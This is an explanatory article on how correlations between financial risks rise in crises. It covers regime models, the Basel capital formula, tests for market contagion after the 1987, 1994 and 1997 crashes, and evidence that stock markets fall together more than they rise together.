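# Correlations that rise in crises: how the dependence between risks changes with conditions

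## What does it mean for the dependence between risks to change with conditions?

Two risks are dependent when learning that one has occurred changes the probability that the other will. The strength of that dependence can vary with conditions. Companies, loans and national stock markets that seem barely related in quiet years often fail or fall together in a crisis. Economists have reported since the 1990s that correlations between national stock markets are higher when prices are falling. This matters to anyone who relies on several things not going wrong at once, such as a saver who spreads money over many countries, a bank with thousands of borrowers or an engineer who installs a backup pump. Crises are rare, so most of their records come from quiet times.

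### Returns, correlation and independence

The return on an investment is its percentage gain or loss over some period. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, roughly how far a typical return lies from the average. If a share's monthly returns follow a bell curve with an average of 1% and a volatility of 4%, its return will be between −3% and +5% in about two months out of three. A bear market is a long, deep fall in prices, by a common rule of thumb one of at least 20% in a broad index over at least two months. A borrower defaults when it fails to pay what it owes.

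Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between height and weight among 15,494 people in an Indian health survey. Taller people tend to be heavier, with many exceptions.

Investors care about correlation because of diversification, the practice of spreading money over assets that do not move in step, so that gains on some offset losses on others. Suppose n assets all have volatility σ and every pair has correlation ρ. A portfolio with equal amounts of each then has a variance (volatility squared) of

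σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding assets shrinks only the part of a portfolio's variance that depends on the number of assets. With 30 assets and a correlation of 0.3, the portfolio is about as risky as one of three uncorrelated assets. At a correlation of 0.6, the equivalent number drops to 1.6. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, call a measure of this kind the effective portfolio size. In most of the cases they examined, it was far below the actual number of assets, and it fell further during financial crises. This is the basis for a familiar complaint about diversification, which *Longitudinal market structure detection using a dynamic modularity-spectral algorithm* (2024) repeats in its review of the evidence: correlations between stocks rise exactly when investors most need them to be low.

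The joint probability of two events is the probability that both happen. If the events are independent, so that neither changes the probability of the other, the joint probability is simply the product of the two separate ones. Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. As Vansteenberghe points out, independent quantities have zero correlation, but quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other. Imagine a stock index that is equally likely to rise 10%, fall 10% or stay put, and a trading firm that makes the same profit whenever the index moves, in either direction. The correlation between the index and the profit is exactly zero, yet anyone who knows what the index did knows whether the firm made money. (Statisticians have a separate measure, tail dependence, for the tendency of extreme outcomes to coincide, because a low correlation does not rule it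 out.)

A regime is a lasting state of the world, such as calm or crisis, in which the probabilities of outcomes and the links between them stay roughly fixed. Researchers have to infer regimes from data, and how they do so affects what they can claim. For instance, *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) sorts periods into calm and crisis by how strongly a single common pattern dominates the correlations between stocks. This method may be useful to investors, but it cannot provide evidence that correlations rise in crises, because it labels periods as crises based on their high correlations.

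### Two risks in two regimes

Suppose two companies may each fail in a given year. Nine years in ten are calm, and in a calm year each company fails with probability 2%. One year in ten is a crisis, and in a crisis each fails with probability 30%. The failures are independent within each kind of year, so once we know which kind of year it is, one company's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

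Over all years, each company fails with probability 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. For both to fail in the same year, the probability is 0.04% in calm (2% of 2%) and 9% in crisis (30% of 30%), which gives

0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 9% = 0.936%,

or about once in 107 years.

Somebody who knew only the overall failure rate of 4.8% and squared it would put the chance of a joint failure at 0.23% a year, or once in 434 years. Somebody with records from calm years alone would get 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. The second estimate is more than twenty times too low, even though the 2% failure rate and the finding that the companies fail independently are both correct for calm years. It is too low because 96% of joint failures happen in the one year in ten that the records leave out.

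Multiplying the overall figures gives the wrong answer for a different reason. The companies are independent within each regime but dependent across all years, because a failure is evidence about which regime prevails. Before any news, the probability of a crisis year is 10%. After one company has failed, it is 62.5%, because crises account for 3 of the 4.8 percentage points of failure probability. The probability that the other company fails in the same year rises from 4.8% to 19.5%, even though neither company affects the other. Risks that are independent once a shared cause is known or held fixed are called conditionally independent. If we score each failure as 1 and each survival as 0, the correlation between the two companies is zero in calm years, zero in crisis years and 0.15 over all years together.

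### A shared state or a tightened link

In that example, the dependence comes entirely from the shared state. A crisis makes each company more likely to fail but creates no link between them. A crisis can also change the link between companies. For example, one may owe the other money, which is harmless while both are healthy but ruinous when either is weak. Suppose each company still fails with probability 30% in a crisis, but both fail with probability 20%, rather than the 9% that independence would give. If one company fails in a crisis, the probability that the other also fails is now two in three.

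| Regime | Share of years | Each company fails | Both fail, shared state only | Both fail, link also tightens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Crisis | 10% | 30% | 9% | 20% |
| All years | 100% | 4.8% | 0.936% | 2.036% |

Joint failures become more than twice as common overall, happening about once in 49 years. Yet each company fails equally often in both versions, in calm, in crisis and overall, so studying the companies separately can't reveal the tighter link. Even if we knew for certain that each company had a 30% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance of both failing could be anywhere from zero to 30%. The only direct evidence of that chance is how often both fail in the same crisis.

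In real markets, volatility and correlation can rise together. Ang and Bekaert (2002), in *International Asset Allocation With Regime Shifts*, estimated a two-regime model on monthly returns from American and British shares. Their bear regime covers about 12% of months and lasts about seven months at a time, while the normal regime lasts more than four years. In the bear regime, the volatility of American shares rises from 3.8% to 7.0% a month, that of British shares from 5.2% to 13.7%, and the correlation between the two from 0.45 to 0.61. The evidence for the rise in volatility is overwhelming, but the evidence for the rise in correlation is weak, because a gap at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time even if the true correlation were the same in both regimes.

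Even a real rise in correlation need not come from tighter links between markets. In *How do Regimes Affect Asset Allocation?*, Ang and Bekaert (2003) modelled six markets and regions, each with a fixed sensitivity to the world stock market. Only the world market switches between regimes, with a volatility of 2.8% a month in the quiet one and 5.0% in the volatile one. Correlations between the six were still about 20% higher on average in the volatile regime. When the world market swings more widely and each market's own noise stays the same size, shared movement makes up a larger part of each market's total movement. The model assumes fixed sensitivities, so it cannot prove that they really are fixed. But it does show that correlations can rise in a crisis without any link tightening, which is the difficulty that tests for contagion (a strengthening of the links between markets after a shock)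 have to overcome.

### Why the difference matters

Higher volatility and higher correlation call for different responses from an investor. On the 2002 estimates, a portfolio split evenly between American and British shares has a volatility of 3.8% a month in the normal regime and 9.4% in the bear regime. Had the correlation stayed at 0.45, the bear figure would still be 9.0%, so nearly all of the extra risk comes from larger swings in each market rather than from the higher correlation between them. An investor with this portfolio gains more by holding fewer shares overall than by looking for a better mix of countries. This fits Ang and Bekaert's calculations of the best portfolios, in which foreign shares remained worth holding despite the regimes, and ignoring the regimes cost little so long as the investor could hold only shares. The cost grew once the investor could also move into a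 safe asset. If correlations rose a great deal in crises, spreading investments across countries would stop reducing risk, and the case for foreign shares would be much weaker.

A lender's average loss does not depend on how its loans are related, because expected losses add up across loans. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share the bank will not recover. Dependence changes how the losses bunch together. A bank with 1,000 equal loans and the default probabilities in the example will average 48 defaults a year. If the loans were independent throughout, the count would stay between about 35 and 61 in 19 years out of 20. With the two regimes, the count is practically never near 48. It is near 20 in calm years and near 300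 in crises, and banks hold capital to cover losses in years like the crisis ones.

The regulators' own formula is a shared-state model. As the Basel Committee explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the risks peculiar to single borrowers tend to cancel out in a portfolio of many small loans, and only risks that affect many borrowers still matter. The formula gathers all of these into one factor, which can be read as the state of the economy. In models of this family, as the magazine Risk (2001) put it, shared factors affect only the probability that a borrower defaults, and luck decides the rest. The bank supplies an average default probability, PD, that reflects normal business conditions. The formula converts it into the probability to expect in a downturn so severe that only one year in a thousand is worse:

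downturn PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)].

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R is the correlation between the values of different borrowers' assets. The idea is that a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. G(PD) turns the average probability into a threshold for asset values, the term with 0.999 moves that threshold to where it would stand in the bad year, and N turns the result back into a probability. With R at 0.20, an average default probability of 1% becomes 14.6%. Banks must also estimate the unrecovered share of each loan for a downturn, since collateral may lose value just when borrowers default. Risk weight functions remain part of the international rules, in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter that took effect in January 2022. (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based": banks use their own estimates of default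 probabilities.)

So the regulators adjust the normal-times probability, but they keep R the same in good years and bad, and they treat borrowers as independent once the state of the economy is given. The second assumption greatly affects how predictable crisis losses appear. In a crisis year of the example, independent borrowers produce an average of 300 defaults with a standard deviation of about 14, so the bank can predict its losses fairly well. If every pair of borrowers instead has the tightened link, with its 20% chance of joint failure, the average is still 300 but the standard deviation rises to roughly 330. Some crises would then cause very few defaults and others would wipe out most of the loan book, and making more loans of the same kind would barely narrow the range.

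The same issue arises when multiplying probabilities. The probability that A and B both happen always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given that A has happened. In the shared-state example, that is 4.8% × 19.5%, or 0.936%. Using the overall 4.8% in place of the 19.5% gives too low a figure, and the error compounds as more events are added. For three such companies, multiplying the overall figures gives 0.011%, while the true probability that all three fail is 0.27%, about 24 times as high. If a shared state is the only source of dependence, multiplying within each regime and then averaging over the regimes gives the correct answer. With a tightened link, this method also fails, because the product within the crisis regime is 9% while the true joint probability is 20%.

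Multiplying the risks' separate probabilities can overstate the danger as well as understate it. In the shared-state example, multiplication puts the chance that neither company fails at 90.6%, but the true figure is 91.3%. An engineer who made the same error would slightly underestimate the chance that two necessary parts both work, and greatly underestimate the chance that a part and its backup both fail. If two risks tend to strike under opposite conditions, as drought and flood do, multiplication overstates the chance of suffering both.

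## Do markets become more closely linked in a crisis, or are the shocks only larger?

Closer links or larger shocks would each raise the correlation between two markets. Economists who try to separate the two usually use "contagion" only for links that tighten in a crisis, and "interdependence" for links that are equally strong in calm and crisis. By this usage, an American crash that lowers Canadian share prices is not contagion if Canadian shares always follow American ones that closely.

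Economists disagree about how to define contagion, and Bekaert, Harvey and Ng, in *Market Integration and Contagion*, count this disagreement among the most interesting parts of the debate. The economist Roberto Rigobon admits that he has changed his own definition several times. In *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016), he uses "shift-contagion" for the case where shocks spread more strongly during a crisis, and he believes that most of the profession accepts this narrower term. This section uses "contagion" in that sense.

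### Correlation that rises while nothing changes

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, simulated American and British share returns that follow bell curves with a constant correlation of 0.50. They split the observations into two equal halves by the size of the American return, ignoring its sign. The correlation was 0.21 in the half with small American returns and 0.62 in the half with large ones. Anyone who took these halves for calm and turbulent periods would wrongly conclude that turbulence had roughly tripled the correlation.

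The mechanism is the same as in Ang and Bekaert's six-market model, with American shares in place of the world market. The British return is half the American return plus noise of constant size, so when American moves are larger, they account for a larger share of the British movement. But a one-point American move shifts the expected British return by half a point in both halves of the data.

Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, had already derived the exact formula for such conditional correlations, which are computed only from observations that meet some condition. If returns are normally distributed, the result depends only on the true correlation and the ratio of the sorted return's variance in the chosen subset to its overall variance. In the example, that ratio for American returns is 1.86 in the large half and 0.14 in the small half,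 which is enough to produce correlations of 0.62 and 0.21.

More extreme slices give more extreme answers. With the true correlation still at 0.50, the largest 10% of moves have a correlation of 0.77 and the remaining 90% have one of 0.42. For the largest 1%, the figure is 0.86. A slice can also push the correlation down. Among only the top tenth of gains it is 0.23, because returns within that slice differ fairly little from one another. (This is why tests that look at large falls alone need a different yardstick from tests that look at large moves in either direction.)

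The same pattern appears in real data. Boyer and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.504 between daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. On the half of days when the mark moved most, the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.22 on the other half. On the top 10% of days it was 0.73, compared with 0.39 on the rest. All four figures fall inside the range that normally distributed returns with a constant correlation would produce nine times out of ten. The researchers also simulated returns with changing volatility but a fixed correlation, and the results were nearly identical.

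When they selected volatile months rather than volatile days, the correlation was slightly above the expected range for two of their nine definitions of a volatile month. Boyer and colleagues also warned that risk managers "should not necessarily relax", since other evidence suggested that correlations do change over time. They advised researchers to stop splitting the data by outcome, and instead to estimate a model that allows for separate calm and turbulent regimes before testing whether the correlations in the two regimes differ. Ang and Bekaert used a two-regime model of this kind for American and British shares and found only weak evidence of a higher correlation in the bear regime.

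### Correcting for the size of the shock

The best-known attempt to remove the bias is Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*. They trace the idea to a conference comment by the economist Rob Stambaugh. Let x be the return in the market where the crisis starts and y the return in another market, related by

y = α + βx + e.

Here β is the strength of the link, or how far y moves on average when x moves by one point, and e is noise unrelated to x. The variance of y has two parts, β²Var(x) from the first market and Var(e) from the noise. The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of that variance that comes from x.

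Take the calm-period variance of y as 1, so that ρ² comes from x and 1 − ρ² is noise. In a crisis, the variance of x rises by a proportion δ, so a δ of 3 means that it quadruples. If neither the link nor the noise changes, the part from x grows to (1 + δ)ρ² while the noise stays at 1 − ρ². The total is then 1 + δρ². Dividing the part from x by this total and taking the square root gives the correlation that a researcher would measure in the crisis:

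measured correlation = ρ √[(1 + δ)/(1 + δρ²)].

This is the formula of Boyer and his co-authors in another form. Solved for ρ, it gives an adjusted correlation, which shows what the crisis figure would have been without the extra volatility:

ρ = measured correlation / √[1 + δ(1 − measured correlation²)].

If the adjusted correlation is still well above its normal level, that is evidence of contagion. Otherwise, larger shocks can explain the whole rise.

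The derivation assumes that the noise in the second market is no larger in the crisis than before. It also assumes that the second market does not influence the first, which is a strong assumption for a pair such as Japan and Hong Kong, and that no outside event moves both markets at once, unless the researcher has controlled for it. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged problems with the last two assumptions, but cited preliminary work by Rigobon suggesting that these problems made little difference to the results.

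### The crashes of 1997, 1994 and 1987

Their main test concerns the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. They used daily share indices to compare Hong Kong with each of 27 other markets. The crisis window was the month from 17 October 1997, and the stable period ran from the start of 1996 to the eve of the crash. They used averages of two-day returns because Latin American exchanges had already closed when Hong Kong fell. They also controlled for short-term interest rates in Hong Kong, the United States and the other country, as a rough proxy for shocks common to all markets.

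Without the adjustment, the average correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.20 in the stable period to 0.53 in the crisis. In 15 of the 27 markets, the crisis correlation was significantly higher than the correlation over the whole period, which is contagion by the usual standard. After the adjustment, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and only Italy still met that standard.

| Market | Correlation with Hong Kong, whole period | Crisis month, measured | Crisis month, adjusted | Contagion after adjustment? |
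|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.40 | No |
| Indonesia | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.40 | No |
| Australia | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.56 | No |
| France | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.60 | No |
| Italy | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.62 | Yes |

The size of the correction depends on how much more volatile Hong Kong returns were in the crisis month than over the whole period. For the Dutch correlation to drop from 0.74 to 0.40, the variance of those returns must have been about 6.5 times as large in the crisis month, so the typical swing was about two and a half times as large.

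Forbes and Rigobon repeated the test with daily and weekly returns, with different time windows, and with Thailand, Indonesia or Korea as the origin of the crisis. They also tried leaving out interest rates and measuring returns in local currencies. Before adjustment, the number of markets with contagion ranged from none to 17. After adjustment, it was usually zero or one and never more than four.

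Forbes and Rigobon found much the same in two earlier crises. After the collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994, six markets showed contagion before the adjustment and none did after it. Commentators had often cited Argentina as a victim of contagion. Its correlation with Mexico was 0.86 in the last two weeks of December, but the adjusted figure was 0.50, not far above the 0.40 for the whole period. After the American crash of October 1987, the adjustment reduced the number of markets showing contagion from four to zero, out of nine other large markets. Earlier researchers had found contagion in 1987 without adjusting their figures. One paper that Forbes and Rigobon reviewed had reported that the average correlation among twelve major markets rose from 0.23 before the crash to 0.39 after it.

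So larger shocks can explain a large part of the measured rise in correlation during these crises, without any change in the links between markets. It is harder to tell whether the links stayed the same, because a test can fail to detect a change either because none occurred or because the test is too weak.

### How large a change could the test detect?

A crisis lasting a month contains about 21 trading days. In *Testing for contagion using correlations*, Dungey and Zhumabekova (2001) warned that so few observations seriously reduce the test's chance of detecting real contagion (its power).

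A common version of the test, set out in Dungey and Yalama (2010), makes the problem easy to quantify. It rescales each correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], so that the sampling error no longer depends on the correlation itself. It then compares the difference between crisis and calm with a standard error of

√[1/(T₁ − 3) + 1/(T₂ − 3)],

where T₁ is the number of crisis observations and T₂ the number of calm ones. With 21 crisis days and about 465 calm ones, a market whose normal correlation is 0.35 would need an adjusted crisis correlation of about 0.64 to count as a case of contagion at the usual 5% level. Extra calm data would barely help. Even with an infinite supply of it, the threshold would still be about 0.64, because the 21 crisis days contribute nearly all of the uncertainty.

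The original tests used even less information. For correlations near zero, Forbes and Rigobon report standard errors of about 0.33 in the Hong Kong crisis and 0.50 in the Mexican one, as one would expect from nine and four independent observations. Overlapping two-day returns and the statistical controls use up much of the information in a short window. The finding of "no contagion" in 1994 therefore means very little, because the test could easily have missed a doubling of Mexico's links with other markets.

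Forbes and Rigobon also used a stricter test than usual. Their published statistics equal the rise in correlation divided by the sum of the two standard errors. The usual formula for two independent estimates divides by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. With that formula, Spain would count as a case of contagion from Hong Kong, as Italy already does, and France would fall just short. Neither formula is exactly right here, because the crisis month is also part of the whole period and so the two estimates aren't independent, but the choice between them changes the result for one of the 27 markets.

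The adjusted figures don't look as if nothing changed. In 18 of the 27 markets, the adjusted correlation with Hong Kong was higher in the crisis than in the stable period. In several European markets it more than doubled, with Spain going from 0.21 to 0.58 and Switzerland from 0.20 to 0.52. These increases aren't 18 independent pieces of evidence, because European markets move together and a single piece of European news could have lifted them all. The data seem compatible both with much stronger links between Hong Kong and Europe and with no strengthening at all.

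### Where did the extra volatility come from?

A more basic objection is that the regression above treats every move in Hong Kong as one that other markets respond to. Some moves are purely local, and an increase in those would lower Hong Kong's correlation with other markets. So if a market's correlations hold steady while its purely local moves increase, its links with other markets may well have strengthened.

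Suppose that returns in Hong Kong and the Netherlands each consist of a common shock plus a local shock, and that all three shocks have the same variance. The correlation between the two markets' returns is then 0.50. Now suppose that in a crisis the variance of Hong Kong's returns rises 6.5 times, while both markets respond to the common shock as before and Dutch local shocks stay the same size. The expected correlation depends heavily on whether the common shock, Hong Kong's local shock or both grew.

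| What grew | Correlation expected with unchanged links |
|---|---|
| Only the common shock | 0.92 |
| The common shock and Hong Kong's local shocks, in equal proportion | 0.66 |
| Only Hong Kong's local shocks | 0.20 |

For the same rise in variance, the Forbes–Rigobon formula gives a correlation of 0.83 if the links between markets are unchanged. A measured correlation of 0.75 would be lower than that, so the method would indicate no contagion. Someone who believed that common and local shocks had grown in proportion would expect 0.66 and conclude that there was contagion. If only the common shock had grown, the correlation would reach 0.92 with no change in the links, and the formula could wrongly indicate contagion.

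In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia studied the same crash with a test that accounts for Hong Kong's local shocks. For plausible values of the variance of those shocks, they found contagion in five of 17 countries. In the published version, they note that existing tests could not reject interdependence for 16 of the same 17, which they attribute to unrealistic restrictions on the variance of local shocks. Their own count depends on which values one finds plausible, so it is better evidence that the "no contagion" finding is fragile than that the correct total is five.

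With only two markets, better data can't settle which shocks grew. Dungey, Fry and colleagues (2003), in *Empirical Modelling of Contagion*, compare two accounts of a crisis. In one, both markets become more sensitive to a common shock, perhaps because investors everywhere have become more nervous. In the other, each market's local shocks begin to spill over into the other. The data for each period provide three relevant numbers: two variances and one covariance (the correlation before dividing by the two volatilities). Both accounts can fit these numbers exactly, so no test based on them can tell the accounts apart, however long the records.

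Adding markets helps researchers test for contagion, because the number of covariances grows faster than the number of markets. If sensitivities to the common shock and the sizes of local shocks may all change in the crisis, researchers cannot test for contagion with three markets. With four they can test two links, and with six they can test nine of the 30 possible links. They still have to choose which links to test.

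Feedback causes a similar problem. Suppose two markets each move by half a point for every point the other moves, and their own shocks are equally large. The correlation between them is 0.80. If the variance of the first market's shocks rises tenfold, the measured correlation rises to 0.92. The Forbes–Rigobon adjustment lowers this to 0.63, well below the calm figure of 0.80, even though neither link has changed. The correction in this example is much too large, and it could hide a real strengthening of the links.

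Rigobon's 2016 review generalises the point. Most standard estimates of the links between markets are biased, because markets influence each other and all respond to the same outside events, which the researcher can't observe. The bias depends on the relative size of the different shocks, and variances commonly rise tenfold in episodes of contagion. The bias therefore changes just when the crisis begins, and a researcher may mistake the change for contagion. Rigobon's own earlier adjustment of correlations is open to the same criticism. He concludes that no single technique solves the whole problem and recommends three partial remedies.

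The method he favours for measuring links is identification through heteroskedasticity (variance that is not constant), which uses the change in variance between periods. Suppose two markets affect each other, with no outside shock. There are four unknowns: the strength of the effect in each direction and the variance of each market's own shocks. The data from one period give only three numbers. A second period with different volatility gives three more numbers and adds only two unknowns, the new variances. With six numbers for six unknowns, the researcher can solve for both effects, provided that the two variances did not rise in the same proportion. The method works only if the links are the same in both periods, so it can measure interdependence but assumes there is no shift-contagion.

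Rigobon suggests assuming that only some of the shocks became more variable, which leaves enough information to test whether the links between markets changed. He also suggests comparing how markets respond to positive and negative shocks, and to large and small ones. This comparison can show that the response varies, but not why.

Methods that estimate the whole system of markets at once have produced different answers for the Asian crisis. Wälti (2002) applied one of them to 1997 and 1998 and widely rejected the hypothesis of no contagion. Rigobon's earlier work on the crisis had reached the opposite conclusion, so Wälti ran simulations to find out why. They showed that Rigobon's method can detect contagion only under certain conditions. The disagreement over 1997 thus comes more from the researchers' assumptions than from the data.

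By the figures in Rigobon's review, securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) were worth about $860 billion in 2007, less than 4% of a financial sector of more than $25 trillion. Their collapse still damaged markets around the world in the 2008 crisis. This could mean that the links between markets tightened, but they may always have been stronger than people thought. Rigobon complains that economists tend to call it contagion when markets move together more than they expected. He also points out that the troubles of Brazil in 1999, Turkey in 2000 and Argentina in 2002 had little effect beyond a few close neighbours such as Uruguay. Forbes and Rigobon had picked three crashes that did spread, so their results can't show how often a crash fails to spread.

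### What "no contagion" means for an investor

An investor's losses depend on how prices actually move, so the adjustment does not reduce them. Suppose a portfolio is split evenly between Hong Kong and Dutch shares, which in calm times each have a volatility of 1% a day and have a correlation of 0.35. The variance of Hong Kong returns then rises 6.5 times, while β and the noise stay the same.

| | Calm | Crisis, no contagion |
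|---|---|---|
| Volatility of Hong Kong shares | 1.00% | 2.55% |
| Volatility of Dutch shares | 1.00% | 1.29% |
| Measured correlation | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Volatility of the portfolio | 0.82% | 1.78% |

The portfolio becomes more than twice as risky, even though there has been no contagion in the economist's sense. Someone who used the crisis volatilities but kept the correlation at 0.35, because it was the "true" figure, would get 1.62% and underestimate the risk. The adjusted correlation is suitable for testing whether a link has changed, but the unadjusted one is correct for estimating crisis losses.

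Hedging, which means holding one position to offset losses on another, works better in a crisis if there is no contagion. An owner of Dutch shares could sell 0.35 units of Hong Kong shares for every unit of Dutch shares held. If β stays at 0.35, this leaves only the noise, which has a volatility of 0.94% a day in calm and crisis alike. The hedge removes about 6% of the Dutch shares' volatility in calm times and 28% in the crisis, because the unhedged shares become more volatile. If β doubles to 0.70, the same hedge is too small and leaves a volatility of 1.29% a day in the crisis. Boyer and colleagues started from the worry that hedges fail when people most need them, which a higher β would justify but a higher measured correlation alone would not.

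The evidence from these crises isn't strong enough to establish that links stay constant, so an investor can't safely estimate β from plentiful calm data and rely on it alone to work out the damage from a shock of any size. The evidence does show that calm-period links combined with larger shocks can produce most of the rise in correlation, so calm-period estimates are a sensible starting point for estimating losses. But the tests could easily have missed a doubling of β, and methods that make different assumptions do find changes. A cautious investor would therefore repeat the calculation with stronger links. Raising β to 0.70 increases the example portfolio's crisis volatility from 1.78% to 2.22% a day.

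## Do stock markets fall together more than they rise together?

The tests in the previous section compared crises with calm periods, and their results were hard to interpret because shocks are larger in crises. Comparing large falls with large rises avoids part of this problem. If returns follow a symmetric distribution such as the bell curve, selecting only the large moves distorts the correlation equally for falls and rises, so a higher correlation for falls needs another explanation. Economists have repeatedly found such a gap in share returns, although some of the estimates use very few months of data.

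### What a normal distribution predicts

The usual measure is the exceedance correlation, which is the correlation between two markets' returns in only those periods when both rose or both fell by more than a chosen threshold. For a threshold of −10%, it uses only the months in which both markets lost more than 10%.

For normally distributed returns, the exceedance correlation shrinks towards zero as the threshold moves further from the average. In Longin and Solnik's example, two markets with normal returns and an overall correlation of 0.80 have an exceedance correlation of 0.48 at one standard deviation from the average, 0.36 at two, 0.24 at three and 0.14 at four.

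The largest moves in the previous section had the highest correlations because they combined months when both markets rose sharply with months when both fell sharply. An exceedance correlation uses only one of these groups. For the falls, it measures whether, among months when both markets did badly, deeper falls in one went with deeper falls in the other.

Large falls can coincide often even when the exceedance correlation is low. In the same example, when one market falls by more than two standard deviations, the other does so about 43% of the time, compared with about 2% if the markets were independent. An exceedance correlation of 0.3 may therefore indicate unusually strong dependence if a normal distribution with the same overall correlation would give 0.1.

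### Five stock markets from 1959 to 1996

Longin and Solnik used 456 monthly returns for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and paired the American market with each of the others. Joint crashes are too rare for a simple calculation to be reliable, so they turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. For a wide range of distributions, the returns beyond a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. Three numbers describe each market's curve: how often returns cross the threshold, how widely they spread beyond it and how slowly the largest ones die out. A seventh number, α, describes the link between the two markets. Longin and Solnik convert it into a correlation of extremes,

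ρ = 1 − α²,

which is 0 if extreme returns are unrelated and 1 if they are completely dependent.

The estimate also uses months when only one market crosses its threshold, so it tends to be higher than an exceedance correlation calculated directly. For normally distributed returns with an overall correlation of 0.52 and a threshold at the average, the direct figure is 0.28, while Longin and Solnik's method gives 0.51. Their estimates therefore need to be compared with a benchmark for normal returns calculated in the same way, which Longin and Solnik obtained by simulation. The table gives their results for the United States and Britain, with standard errors in brackets.

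| Threshold, in percentage points from the average return | Both markets below it | Both markets above it | Normal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 (0.045) | 0.415 (0.051) | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.579 (0.055) | 0.353 (0.065) | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.553 (0.072) | 0.360 (0.090) | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.600 (0.113) | 0.293 (0.140) | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.676 (0.131) | 0.189 (0.173) | 0.21 |

The correlation for upward moves declines much as the benchmark does, but the correlation for downward moves increases to about three times the benchmark.

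By the fitted model, when American shares were more than 10 points below their average, British shares were also that far below theirs about 74% of the time. With the normal benchmark of 0.21, the figure would have been about 25%. For rises of the same size, the model gives about 19%. An investor who assumed normal returns would therefore have been roughly right about how often the two markets boom together, but would have greatly underestimated how often they crash together.

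The estimate of 74% is very uncertain, though. Only about seven American months in 38 years were that bad, and about six were that good. Moving 0.676 by two standard errors in either direction changes the estimate to just under 50% or nearly 100%. Longin and Solnik point out that the British market had 19 months below −10%, so the crash of October 1987 can't explain the result by itself. This is more reassuring about the British side of the estimate than the American side.

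They also chose thresholds by simulation, balancing the noise of a very small sample against the bias from including ordinary months. For losses, this left 16 to 25 months per country. At these thresholds, the correlation averages 0.505 for losses and 0.124 for gains across the four pairs. The gap is statistically significant for Britain, France and Germany. For Japan, the figures are 0.311 and 0.077, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

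In the same test at the five fixed thresholds, the correlation is higher for falls in all 20 comparisons (four pairs at five thresholds), but the gap is significant at the 5% level in only ten. Significance can depend on the choice of threshold. For Britain the gap is significant at 3 and 10 points but not at 0, 5 or 8, and for Japan it is never significant. The 20 comparisons also overlap, because a month beyond 10 points is also beyond 5, and every pair includes the United States. The direction of the gap therefore seems fairly secure for the European markets, but its size at any one threshold does not.

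Longin and Solnik conclude that correlation rises in bear markets and that volatility by itself has no such effect. The term "bear market" is loose here, because their method picks out single months of large losses, which can occur during a long rise in prices.

### American portfolios against the American market

International crashes might be a special case, since national markets differ in their currencies, trading hours and investors. Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, looked for the same pattern within one country. Using 1,852 weekly returns from July 1963 to December 1998, they compared 43 portfolios of American shares with the whole American market. Each portfolio grouped companies by a shared feature, such as industry, size or recent returns.

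For each portfolio, they calculated exceedance correlations with the market at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations on both sides of the average. They then measured the distance from a normal distribution with the same overall correlation:

H = √[Σ wᵢ (mᵢ − dᵢ)²].

For threshold i, dᵢ is the exceedance correlation in the data and mᵢ is the one the normal distribution implies. The weights wᵢ add up to one and are larger for thresholds with more observations. An H of 0.10 means that the correlations in the data typically differ from those the normal distribution implies by about 10 percentage points.

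H averaged 0.116 for falls but only 0.030 for rises. In the falling weeks, the average correlation with the market was about 0.88, compared with about 0.76 under a normal distribution. Ang and Chen could reject the normal distribution at the 1% level for falls in all 43 portfolios, but for rises they could reject it at the 5% level in just nine. The results held for daily, weekly and monthly returns, for three ways of weighting the thresholds, and with the October 1987 crash excluded.

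Weekly data give this study many more observations than Longin and Solnik had, so its estimates are much more precise. But the 43 portfolios group the same shares over the same years in different ways, and a few crashes could affect all of them, so they amount to far fewer than 43 separate tests.

The asymmetry was larger for small companies, for companies whose shares had recently done badly, and for "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to the accounting value of the business. It was largest in petroleum (an H of 0.180 over both sides) and utilities (0.145). Investors often buy shares in these industries for safety, because these shares usually respond less than others to market movements. Ang and Chen suggest that they may offer less protection than people think. They found little support for a popular explanation of the asymmetry, that falling prices make companies riskier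 by leaving them with more debt relative to their value. Among companies of similar size, those with more debt had no more asymmetry.

Ang and Chen also separated the size of the swings from the closeness of the link, which was the main difficulty in the previous section. They estimated each portfolio's β with the market twice, first using only weeks when both returns were below average and then only weeks when both were above. The two estimates would be equal under a normal distribution, but β was higher for falls. The market was also more volatile in falls, at 1.48% a week compared with 1.29% in rises. But in most cases the portfolios' volatility rose roughly in proportion, so the higher β came mainly from the higher correlation. This is some evidence that links within the American market were tighter in falls, beyond any increase in the size of shocks.

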